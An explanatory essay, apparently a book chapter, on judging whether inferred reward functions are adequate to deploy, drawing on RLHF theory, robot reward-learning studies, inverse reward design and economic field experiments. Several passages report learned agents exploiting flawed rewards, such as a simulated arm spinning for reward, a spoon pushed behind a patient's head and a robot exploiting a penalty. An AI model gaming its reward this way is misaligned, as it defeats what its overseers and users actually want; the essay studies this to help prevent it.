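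A machine that acts on a reward function can also create new conditions itself. It searches for whatever gets the highest reward, which may be something people in the records hardly ever did.

### One dinner in a thousand

Suppose a guest likes cream, which adds 2 to a dessert's value, and dislikes nuts, which subtract 1. At each of 1,000 dinners the guest chooses between two desserts, following the Boltzmann model with β = 1. At 999 dinners the choice is between nut cake with cream and nut cake without. At the remaining dinner the choice is between plain nut cake and plain sponge, and the guest has a 27% chance of taking the nut cake despite disliking nuts.

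If that happens, the program's only evidence about nuts points the wrong way. The best-fitting reward function will then give nuts the highest value that the program allows, say 2:

| Dessert | True value | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| Nut cake with cream | 1 | 4 |
| Plain nut cake | −1 | 2 |
| Sponge with cream | 2 | 2 |
| Plain sponge | 0 | 0 |

On new dinners with the same mix of choices, this reward function predicts 88.02% of the guest's choices correctly, and the true one predicts 88.06%. An analyst would need millions of dinners to notice the difference. But a program that serves the dessert with the highest inferred value will serve nut cake with cream when the guest would prefer sponge with cream, and observing another million dinners where the choice is about cream would not correct the mistake.

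The example is adapted from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). The paper proves that in a case like this, a program that acts on the best-fitting reward function loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons it has.

They also prove that a more cautious program can avoid the loss. It values each option at the lowest value reasonably consistent with the data, rather than at the best estimate. In the example, 999 dinners show that cream is worth at least about 1.8, but a single dinner does not rule out that nuts are worth −2. The cautious value is therefore about −0.2 for nut cake with cream and about 1.8 for sponge with cream, so the program serves the sponge. With this rule, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

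The guarantee holds only if the data cover whatever makes the best option good. The guest was never offered sponge with cream, but the records contain plenty of evidence about cream. Without that evidence, the program would have no basis for serving cream.

The guarantee also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For more complex functions, such as neural networks, Zhu and colleagues could only prove a limit that includes an error more data does not remove. Coverage is another problem. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) concluded that, for language models, coverage is probably so poor in realistic cases that a program is unlikely to learn the best policy from a fixed dataset.

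### Robots that passed the test and failed the task

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same kind of failure in simulated robots. A neural network learned a reward function from 52,326 comparisons between pairs of recordings. A robot then trained on the learned reward, and the researchers compared it with a robot trained on the true one:

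| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the recordings for the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further towards the head was correlated with success. The network learned to reward that movement instead of closeness to the mouth, and the robot kept moving the spoon until it was behind the patient's head. This is *causal confusion*, in which a learned function relies on something that was only correlated with what people cared about.

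In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could. Faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm on the recordings, where joints moved at ordinary speeds, but the spinning arm moved so fast that speed outweighed everything else despite its small weight.

The learned reward function gave the spinning arm a score of 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward only 3.4, while the true reward function gave them −42.7 and −5.6. This rules out the explanation that the robots were simply bad at pursuing the learned reward.

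Higher accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably lead to better robot behaviour. When the researchers added noise to the comparisons, some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. In another version of the feeding task, the network had no information about the food. Success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot with the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without that information.

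Tien and colleagues improved some results by changing the network's inputs. Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds helped the reaching arm, and adding an input that showed directly whether a scratch had taken place helped a great deal in the itch-scratching task. Both changes require knowing what matters in the task. They also tried penalising the robot for straying from the training data, much as developers of language models penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. The robot did even worse, because it learned to exploit the penalty as well.

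A computer generated all the comparisons from a known reward function, so human biases cannot explain the failures. But the training setup also made failures more likely than necessary. If somebody had compared new recordings once the arm started spinning, the network would probably have learned that spinning was bad.

*Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, argues that developers need much more data on bad behaviour, because successful demonstrations show a model what finishing the task looks like, but not how a robot might finish it clumsily or dangerously. In the paper's tests, the models' assessments matched people's rankings less and less as tasks needed finer execution or had unstated requirements.

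### Which errors matter

Results on language models since 2025 confirm that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test only partly predicts how well it will work in use. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that its scores predicted performance well when the reward model picked one of several answers written by a chatbot. The scores were less reliable when developers used the reward model to train the chatbot, because accuracy was necessary for good results but not sufficient.

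In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the ranking of two reward models depended on how long chatbots were trained with them. Both reward models were language models that reasoned before judging an answer, and one had received extra training as a judge. The chatbot trained with that judge reached a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the chatbot trained with the ordinary judge was at 542. Among judges that did not reason first, the one with extra training stayed ahead throughout.

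To explain such results, we need to know which errors affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse *policy gradient* methods, which gradually make a model more likely to give answers that score above its current average. In the simplest case, the push towards an answer is

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a chatbot gives a poor answer 69% of the time, a mediocre one 30% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.16. Training pushes the chatbot towards the mediocre answer by its probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.10. This is about twelve times the push towards the excellent answer, so the chatbot may get stuck giving mediocre answers. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent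 answer gets a positive push. This would count as an error in an accuracy test, although it helps the chatbot improve.

Shang and colleagues also prove that errors about very improbable answers have little effect, provided training is short enough. This is compatible with the nut cake example, because the program there went straight to the option with the highest inferred value, whereas a policy gradient method starts from what the model already does. The guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. Under typical simplifying assumptions, to limit the effect to 1%, the answers must start with a probability below about one in two million for one unit of training time, and below one in 48 billion for two.

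Accuracy measures designed using the theory give more weight to harmful errors. These measures usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak. The same reward function can be good enough for one starting model and training method and bad for another, so no single accuracy score can establish whether it is good enough.

### The ant that lost the use of two legs

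A more demanding check is to change the environment and see whether the inferred reward still produces sensible behaviour. The disabled ant described earlier comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). The paper's method, AIRL, trains one program to tell an expert's steps from a learner's, and trains the learner to make its steps look like the expert's. The reward function comes from what the first program learns about the difference.

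They compared AIRL with GAIL, which uses similar training but produces only a policy. The scores below show how well each ant ran forward:

| What the ant used | Undamaged ant | Two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Policy copied from the expert (GAIL) | 1,359 | −59 |
| Inferred reward that depends only on the state (AIRL) | 1,089 | 130 |
| True reward | 1,538 | 316 |

Anyone choosing a method by its score on the undamaged ant would have chosen GAIL. They would also have preferred a version of AIRL whose rewards could depend on actions, which scored 1,239 on the undamaged ant but failed to move the disabled one forward. Fu and colleagues also tested what happened when they moved the walls of a small maze. Most of the learned reward functions still favoured the old path, which was now blocked.

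The successful reward function transferred only partly, since the disabled ant scored about 41% as much with it as with the true reward. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) repeated the test in *f-IRL* and got similar scores, 141 with their own method and 146 with maximum entropy IRL. All the successful methods used rewards that depended only on the state, so this restriction may have mattered more than the details of AIRL. Ni and colleagues could not get their own version of AIRL to work even on the undamaged ant, despite extensive tuning.

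Later work has broadened the test. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) altered the physics of five simulated tasks and trained new policies from scratch on the inferred rewards. But success after one change is weak evidence of success after another. A simulated ant that copes with disabled legs might still fail on ice, so the tester has to guess in advance which changes are likely.

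### Looking inside a reward function

An analyst can also examine a reward function before any machine acts on it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) expect this to become easier than examining the behaviour of advanced machines. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can't predict which turns a friend will take to the airport, but can easily understand that the friend is going there.

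Researchers studied a simple game in which a player earns a reward of 1 for reaching a green square. A neural network learned the reward function from examples and matched the true rewards closely. They then made a *saliency map*, which shows how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. The map suggested that the network did not use the square's position before the player's move, although that position is needed to determine whether the player reached the square.

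This led them to suspect that the network simply gave 1 whenever it could see no green square, since a player who reaches the square covers it. To test this, they made up situations that never occurred in the game:

| Situation | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No green square anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| The player reaches one of two squares | 1 | About 0 |
| Many squares, one of which the player reaches | 1 | Negative |

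The researchers had found a serious error, but it did not always matter. A player trained on the faulty reward in a game with two green squares did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. That player would fail in a game with an object that destroys the squares, because it would go straight for that object.

The same thing happened with the video game *Seaquest*. The learned reward function relied mainly on the score shown on the screen, and its output became very noisy when the researchers hid the score. A player trained on this noisy reward still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward in the same conditions.

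A saliency map treats every change in the output as equally important. Doubling all the rewards changes the output a lot without changing the best policy. Swapping the two best options may change the output only slightly but lead the machine to choose the wrong one. Michaud and colleagues therefore warn that their tools raise false alarms and can miss real problems. The tools are still useful for explaining a failure after it happens. Tien and colleagues, for example, used saliency maps to trace the spinning arm to the small positive weight on joint speed.

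A newer tool, *PoEM* (2026), tries to predict the behaviour directly. It combines language models already trained on other rewards to estimate what training on a new reward would produce, and calculates a coverage score that indicates how far to trust the estimate. Within one collection of models, higher coverage generally meant better predictions, but no single threshold worked for all collections. In one collection, the method recovered more than half of the improvement from real training even though coverage was close to zero. A developer could use such a forecast to spot bad behaviour before running the training, although somebody would still have to recognise the behaviour as bad.

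### Measuring the distance from an unknown truth

STARC and EPIC avoid one weakness of saliency maps, since changes such as doubling every reward don't affect them. But they measure the distance between two reward functions, so an analyst needs the true function to find out how wrong an inferred one is. Michaud and colleagues point out that people use reward learning precisely when they cannot write down the true reward. Researchers can therefore use these distances to test methods in simulations, where they choose the true reward, but not to measure how well a method has inferred a real person's preferences.

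Even when the true reward is known, how close a learned reward appears to it can depend on which situations the analyst uses to compare them. Tien and colleagues used EPIC to measure how far rewards learned from noisy and noise-free comparisons were from the true reward. The rewards learned from noisy comparisons were closer than the noise-free ones in the situations covered by the training data, but further away in the situations that the trained robots actually got into.

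An analyst who doesn't know the true reward can still measure the distance between two inferred rewards, for example ones learned from different halves of the records. A large distance shows that at least one is wrong. A small distance is weaker evidence that they are right, because both may contain the same mistake. Two networks trained on recordings of spoons that approach from the front could learn the same reward, one that is highest when the spoon is behind the patient's head.

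*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) shows how much more researchers can learn when they know the right answers. The researchers trained a small language model on questions with known answers, using a reward that estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Throughout training, they compared the reward with an answer key it had never used. Across the 25,600 answers in each run, the estimated probabilities differed from the real success rates by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a rival reward. The average reward never rose above the model's true accuracy, so the model had not learned to earn rewards for wrong answers. Researchers can't check a household assistant this way, because there is no answer key for what its owner wants.

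## How can one judge whether an inferred model is good enough to deploy?

Nobody can show that an inferred reward function is exactly right without knowing people's true preferences, but few uses need it to be exact. It needs to be *adequate*, meaning accurate enough for a stated use, in stated conditions, given the stated consequences of an error. For example, the model in Google Maps might be adequate for suggesting routes to drivers who have entered a destination, where the map is up to date and a bad suggestion delays them by only a few minutes. The same model might be inadequate for an ambulance, because that delay could harm the patient.

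The most direct evidence of adequacy comes from changing people's circumstances and checking whether the model predicts what they do next.

### Predicting what people do after a change

In 1997 Mexico began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school, under a programme called PROGRESA. The monthly payments ranged from 70 pesos for a child in the third grade to 255 for a girl in the ninth. To measure the effect, the programme randomly assigned 320 villages to take part and 186 to serve as a comparison.

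Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, used this experiment to test a model in which a married couple plans ahead and decides each year whether to have another child and whether each older child will study, work or stay at home. They fitted the model only to families who were not receiving the payments. The price of schooling did not vary among these families, so the data could not directly show how they respond to it. But a child at school gives up the chance to earn, and children's wages did vary, for example with the distance to a city. The model uses the response to lost wages to predict the response to a subsidy.

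The final version of the study is Wolpin and Todd (2006), *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*. The 2003 version gives these attendance rates for children aged 12 to 15 in 1998:

| | Girls, predicted | Girls, actual | Boys, predicted | Boys, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages without the payments | 61.8% | 66.5% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| Villages with the payments | 74.9% | 74.4% | 77.1% | 76.3% |

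The model predicted attendance in the villages with the payments to within one percentage point, although it had used no data on any family receiving them. But it underestimated attendance in the other villages by about four or five points, so some of this accuracy may have come from errors that cancelled out.

Todd and Wolpin also compared the predicted and measured effects of the payments. For girls, the model predicted a rise in attendance of 6 to 10 points, depending on the comparison group, and the measured rise was 8 to 12. For boys, it predicted 8 to 11 points, but the measured rise was only 3 to 7. The model's error for boys may be smaller than it looks, because most of their results were too imprecise to rule out zero effect, and in a larger sample that included families with land, the payments affected boys about as much as girls. The model failed most clearly for children who had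 finished sixth grade but were behind for their age. It overestimated attendance in this group by 7 points for girls and 8 for boys, though the group included only 66 girls and 96 boys.

A ministry could reasonably use this model to plan how many school places it will need. It would have less reason to trust the model on whether paying for boys is worth the money, or on how to reach pupils who have fallen behind.

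Todd and Wolpin then simulated untried policies. In their simulations, paying only from sixth grade onwards, with larger payments and about the same total cost, increased the gain in schooling by about a quarter. Giving families 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions achieved only a fifth of the original gain, at about nine times the cost. The experiment supports the first forecast better than the second, because the first policy is closer to the one it tested. Both forecasts assume that children's wages stay the same. If wages rose by 25% because fewer children were looking for work, the original programme's benefit for boys would shrink by almost a third.

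Even perfect forecasts would not show what the children wanted, because the reward function in the model belongs to their parents.

An earlier test predicted demand for an option that did not yet exist. Before San Francisco's BART rail system was running, Daniel McFadden's team surveyed commuters and used a model of their choices to forecast how many would take the train. The team interviewed the same people again in 1975. McFadden recounts in Access Magazine that the official forecast was for BART to carry about 15% of work trips. The model predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure was 6.2%. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977) calls BART's opening an exceptional opportunity to test such models, because nobody could have fitted them to the behaviour they were predicting.

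An error of 0.1 points must be partly luck, because even in a survey of 5,000 commuters, chance alone would typically move a share of 6% by about 0.3 points. But luck cannot explain the gap between the model's forecast and the official one. Access Magazine reports that BART had also expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400. It adds that few later forecasts for other cities came close, although McFadden's models were freely available. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* cites a 1989 study of ten American rail projects in which forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average. McFadden's success therefore shows that a choice model can forecast accurately, but it is poor evidence of how accurate the next forecast will be.

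Interventions have also supported some newer models. Rawat and Rust report that the model in the serialised fiction study described earlier correctly predicted how readers' behaviour would change in a field experiment.

### Has the machine seen enough?

Experiments on this scale are impossible for most household robots. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) propose a way for a robot to check on its own, while a person is teaching it, whether it has seen enough demonstrations to do the task acceptably. They call this problem *demonstration sufficiency*.

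The robot uses Bayes' theorem and the Boltzmann model to work out how probable each reward function is. It then draws many reward functions at random according to these probabilities, and for each one calculates

(value of the best policy − value of the robot's policy) / (value of the best policy − value of acting at random).

Regret here is scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. The robot finds the level that 95% of the results do not exceed, with a small correction for the limited number of draws. If that level is below the person's chosen threshold, such as 0.3, the robot reports that it has seen enough.

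In the example of the guest and the two slices of cake, suppose the program serves a small slice. If the guest likes small slices, the regret is 0. If the guest likes large slices, it is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which is worse than chance. After one dinner, the program assigns a probability of 0.88 to the guest liking small slices, so more than 5% of the draws have a regret of 2 and the program needs more evidence. After two dinners, the probability is 0.98, so the bound falls to 0 and the program stops collecting observations.

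If the guest was only being polite, the program has approved a wrong model. The bound accounts for uncertainty about the reward function but assumes that the behavioural model is correct. If we instead allow for half of all guests who like large slices being too polite to take one in company, the probability that the guest likes small slices never rises above two thirds, and the bound stays at 2 however many dinners the program observes. Even a smaller change, from β = 2 to β = 0.5, would raise the number of dinners the program needs from two to six.

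In simulations on a grid and a road where the Boltzmann model suited the demonstrator, the robot was nearly always right about whether its regret was below the threshold. The method needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than stopping once the robot could predict every demonstration held out for testing. Stopping when the robot's policy no longer changed was much less reliable, because several demonstrations in a row may repeat the same information.

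When Trinh and colleagues mixed in poor demonstrations, the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough in fewer than 5% of cases, as long as less than about 20% of the demonstrations were poor. In a study with 11 people, 14% of the demonstrations on the grid were mistakes, and the method still finished after seeing what to do in 22% of the squares, compared with 64% for the held-out rule. These results are reassuring about occasional mistakes, but not about behaviour that regularly hides a person's preference, such as a polite guest taking the small slice at nearly every dinner.

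Older guarantees require far more data. With Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for apprenticeship learning, a robot would need about 65,000 demonstrations to ensure that its regret on the grid is below 0.5, and 1.6 million to ensure that it is below 0.1. Part of the difference comes from trusting the Boltzmann model, under which each action is strong evidence.

The method can also compare the robot's policy with an existing policy known to be safe. This comparison is often more useful for deciding whether to deploy, because a company usually wants to know whether the new system improves on its current one.

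### A short exam for a machine

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, consider a tester who knows what goals a machine should have and needs to check whether it has them. They look for a test, like a driving test, with as few questions as possible. A machine passes with a tolerance of ε if its policy is never more than ε worse than the best policy from any starting state.

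A few answers can settle a great deal if the machine acts rationally on a reward function that is a weighted sum of features, and the tester knows the features. Consider the guest who likes cream and, to a lesser extent, dislikes nuts. There are four desserts, sponge or nut cake with or without cream, and so six pairs to compare. The tester needs to ask the assistant about only two of them:

1. Is plain sponge better than plain nut cake? A yes means that nuts have a negative weight.
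2. Is nut cake with cream better than plain sponge? A yes means that cream outweighs nuts.

An assistant that answers yes to both questions must rank all four desserts as the guest does. The assistant that learned to like nuts from a single unlucky dinner would fail the first.

The test can be this short only because it assumes that preferences are a weighted sum of features. If an assistant disliked nuts on their own but liked them with cream, it could answer both questions correctly and still serve nut cake with cream when the guest would prefer sponge with cream. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be as complex as necessary, so a feature for "nuts with cream" would solve this problem, but the tester has to know to include it.

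They also show that observing a machine's actions can never prove that it is perfectly aligned. A machine that has no preference between desserts may happen to serve the right one whenever the tester is watching. But if the tester can design the environments, observing a rational machine in just two of them can, in theory, be enough to verify its behaviour in infinitely many others.

The exam measures agreement with an answer key, and someone has to supply that key. For people who can't write down their own reward function, Brown and colleagues suggest inferring it from their preferences and using the inferred function to generate the questions. If choices people made out of politeness are wrongly inferred to be what they like, an assistant that has made the same error will pass the exam.

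### Evidence with different weaknesses

Adding a different kind of evidence often helps more than collecting more of the same kind. Useful sources include what people do when observed and when alone, what they say they want, and whether they later endorse or regret the result.

Agreement between two sources is most informative when their errors would have different causes. This is why the list that hid each Saudi husband's own view was a useful check on the direct survey. A survey of employees that their manager will read adds much less to a record of what they do in front of that manager, because the same pressure can distort both.

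Later endorsement can also mislead. Bob, for example, would thank the recommender that turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Approval is therefore better evidence when the machine has had little chance to change the person's mind.

When sources disagree, the designers don't immediately know which is right, so the model isn't ready for any use that depends on the answer.

### Caution in new situations

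Some doubts about the model will remain at release, and a machine can take account of them when it acts. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes Alice, an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she rewards speed and penalises grass. If the robot then comes to a field of lava, which her reward function does not penalise, it will drive straight in if it takes the function literally.

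*Inverse reward design* treats the reward function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, much as IRL treats behaviour. The robot assumes that she chose it because it led to good results in the places she had in mind. Those places had no lava, so a reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same results there. The two functions therefore explain what she wrote equally well. The robot considers both, plans for the worse case, and goes round the lava.

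The same reasoning applies to a reward function inferred from behaviour, whose values may be almost arbitrary for anything not in the records. In another of the paper's examples, two sensors had always identified the same squares as targets. When one sensor indicated a target and the other indicated grass on some squares, the cautious robot went to a square where both indicated a target.

This caution has a drawback, since the robot would also avoid a harmless gravel path if it had never seen gravel. If every route crosses something new, it has to stop or ask for help. The caution also doesn't prevent mistakes in familiar situations, because a machine that has observed people accept a thousand late meetings won't treat another one as unusual.

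### A scheduling assistant

Suppose a company uses an assistant to arrange meetings. In the records, junior staff accept 90% of their manager's invitations to 6 p.m. meetings, so the assistant infers that they like meeting late. All figures in this example are illustrative.

With the Boltzmann model and β = 1, an acceptance rate of 90% means that accepting is worth 2.2 more than declining. The assistant credits all of this to the meeting. The company then runs several tests:

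| Test | What the model predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Check invitations left out of the training data | 90% accept | 90% accept |
| Move the late meetings from Tuesday to Thursday | 90% accept | 89% accept |
| Ask staff in a survey that shows their names | Most approve | 80% approve |
| Let staff decline without the manager finding out | 90% accept | 20% accept |
| Ask anonymously, a month later, if they were glad of the late slot | Most were | 22% were |

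The model passes the first three tests. Moving the meetings is a real intervention, but it changes the day without changing the pressure. The model would also pass the check for demonstration sufficiency. The program might compare the explanation that staff like late meetings and accept 90% of the time with the explanation that they dislike them and accept 10% of the time. Two acceptances would then make the first explanation 81 times as likely as the second, and the bound on regret would fall to zero. The model would do equally well on an exam based on the same records.

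Letting staff decline privately exposes the error. An acceptance rate of 20% means that the meeting itself is worth 1.4 less to them than declining, so avoiding the manager's disapproval must have been worth 3.6. The company can discover this by asking only a few people. If staff really liked late meetings, the chance of only four acceptances in 20 private invitations would be less than one in a billion. Another 10,000 public invitations would not have revealed the error. Tung and colleagues choose scenes for their robot on the same principle.

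Even 20% could be too high if staff suspect the company can read the assistant's records, or if a team has only one junior member and the manager will know who declined.

What the company should do next depends on whether the assistant suggests times or books them. Suppose a welcome suggestion saves someone 10 minutes of emails, and an unwelcome one takes a minute to dismiss. A welcome booking saves 12 minutes, and an unwelcome one costs an hour of the evening. If we take the acceptance rate as the share of people who want the meeting, the average result per person is:

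| | If 90% want it | If 20% want it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a late slot that staff can decline privately | 8.9 minutes gained | 1.2 minutes gained |
| Book the late slot | 4.8 minutes gained | 45.6 minutes lost |

The model is adequate for suggestions even though it is wrong about most of the staff, because mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. For bookings it is adequate only if at least 83% of people want the slot. The public records appeared to meet that standard, which is why the company needed the private test.

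But a suggestion does little harm only if people feel free to turn it down. If the manager sees who declines, 90% will accept although only 20% want to, and the average loss will be about 40 minutes, nearly as much as with booking.

The assistant could also ask each person privately before it books anything. If asking takes a minute, then even when 90% want the slot, the average gain is 9.8 minutes, compared with 4.8 for booking without asking. The assistant would also find the staff who prefer late meetings, perhaps because they look after children in the mornings, and could safely book late slots for them.

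After release, the company should keep the private way of declining, because a lack of complaints may mean only that people are afraid to complain. Retraining the assistant on its own bookings would make matters worse, since every late meeting someone attends unwillingly would count as further evidence that the person likes late meetings. The company should also decide in advance what result will stop the bookings. With these costs, it should stop if more than one in six are unwelcome. Without such a rule, people can easily set a warning aside, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about the flattering chatbot.

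### Who should set the threshold?

No test can rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of. Suppose 90% of the staff had accepted the late meetings in private too. They might still have preferred to go home, and accepted only because people who skipped the meetings would lose out on interesting projects. The company could test for this by circulating all the decisions afterwards, but only if someone had suspected it. Testing also cannot settle which of a person's wants should count when they ask on Monday for free evenings and agree on Thursday to stay late.

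The figure of 83% is also less objective than it looks, because it assumes that an hour of someone's evening is worth 60 minutes of working time. A manager who considers the hour worth only 20 minutes would allow bookings when 63% of people want them. For a parent who has to collect a child from nursery, the hour might be worth 300 minutes, and the threshold would be 96%. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much a mistake matters.

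Trinh and colleagues leave the threshold to the person giving the demonstrations. This works well for someone teaching their own robot, because its mistakes affect them too. In the office, the company chooses the assistant, but the junior staff lose their evenings when it makes mistakes. It would be fairer to let the staff say, privately and individually, how bad an unwelcome meeting is for them, and have the engineers work out the threshold from their answers. A threshold based on the team's average answer would still let the assistant book meetings during the parent's nursery run.

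The company may have good reasons to hold some meetings late whatever the staff prefer, such as including colleagues in another time zone. It can then require people to attend, and the assistant should record those meetings as required and not treat attendance as evidence of what anyone likes.
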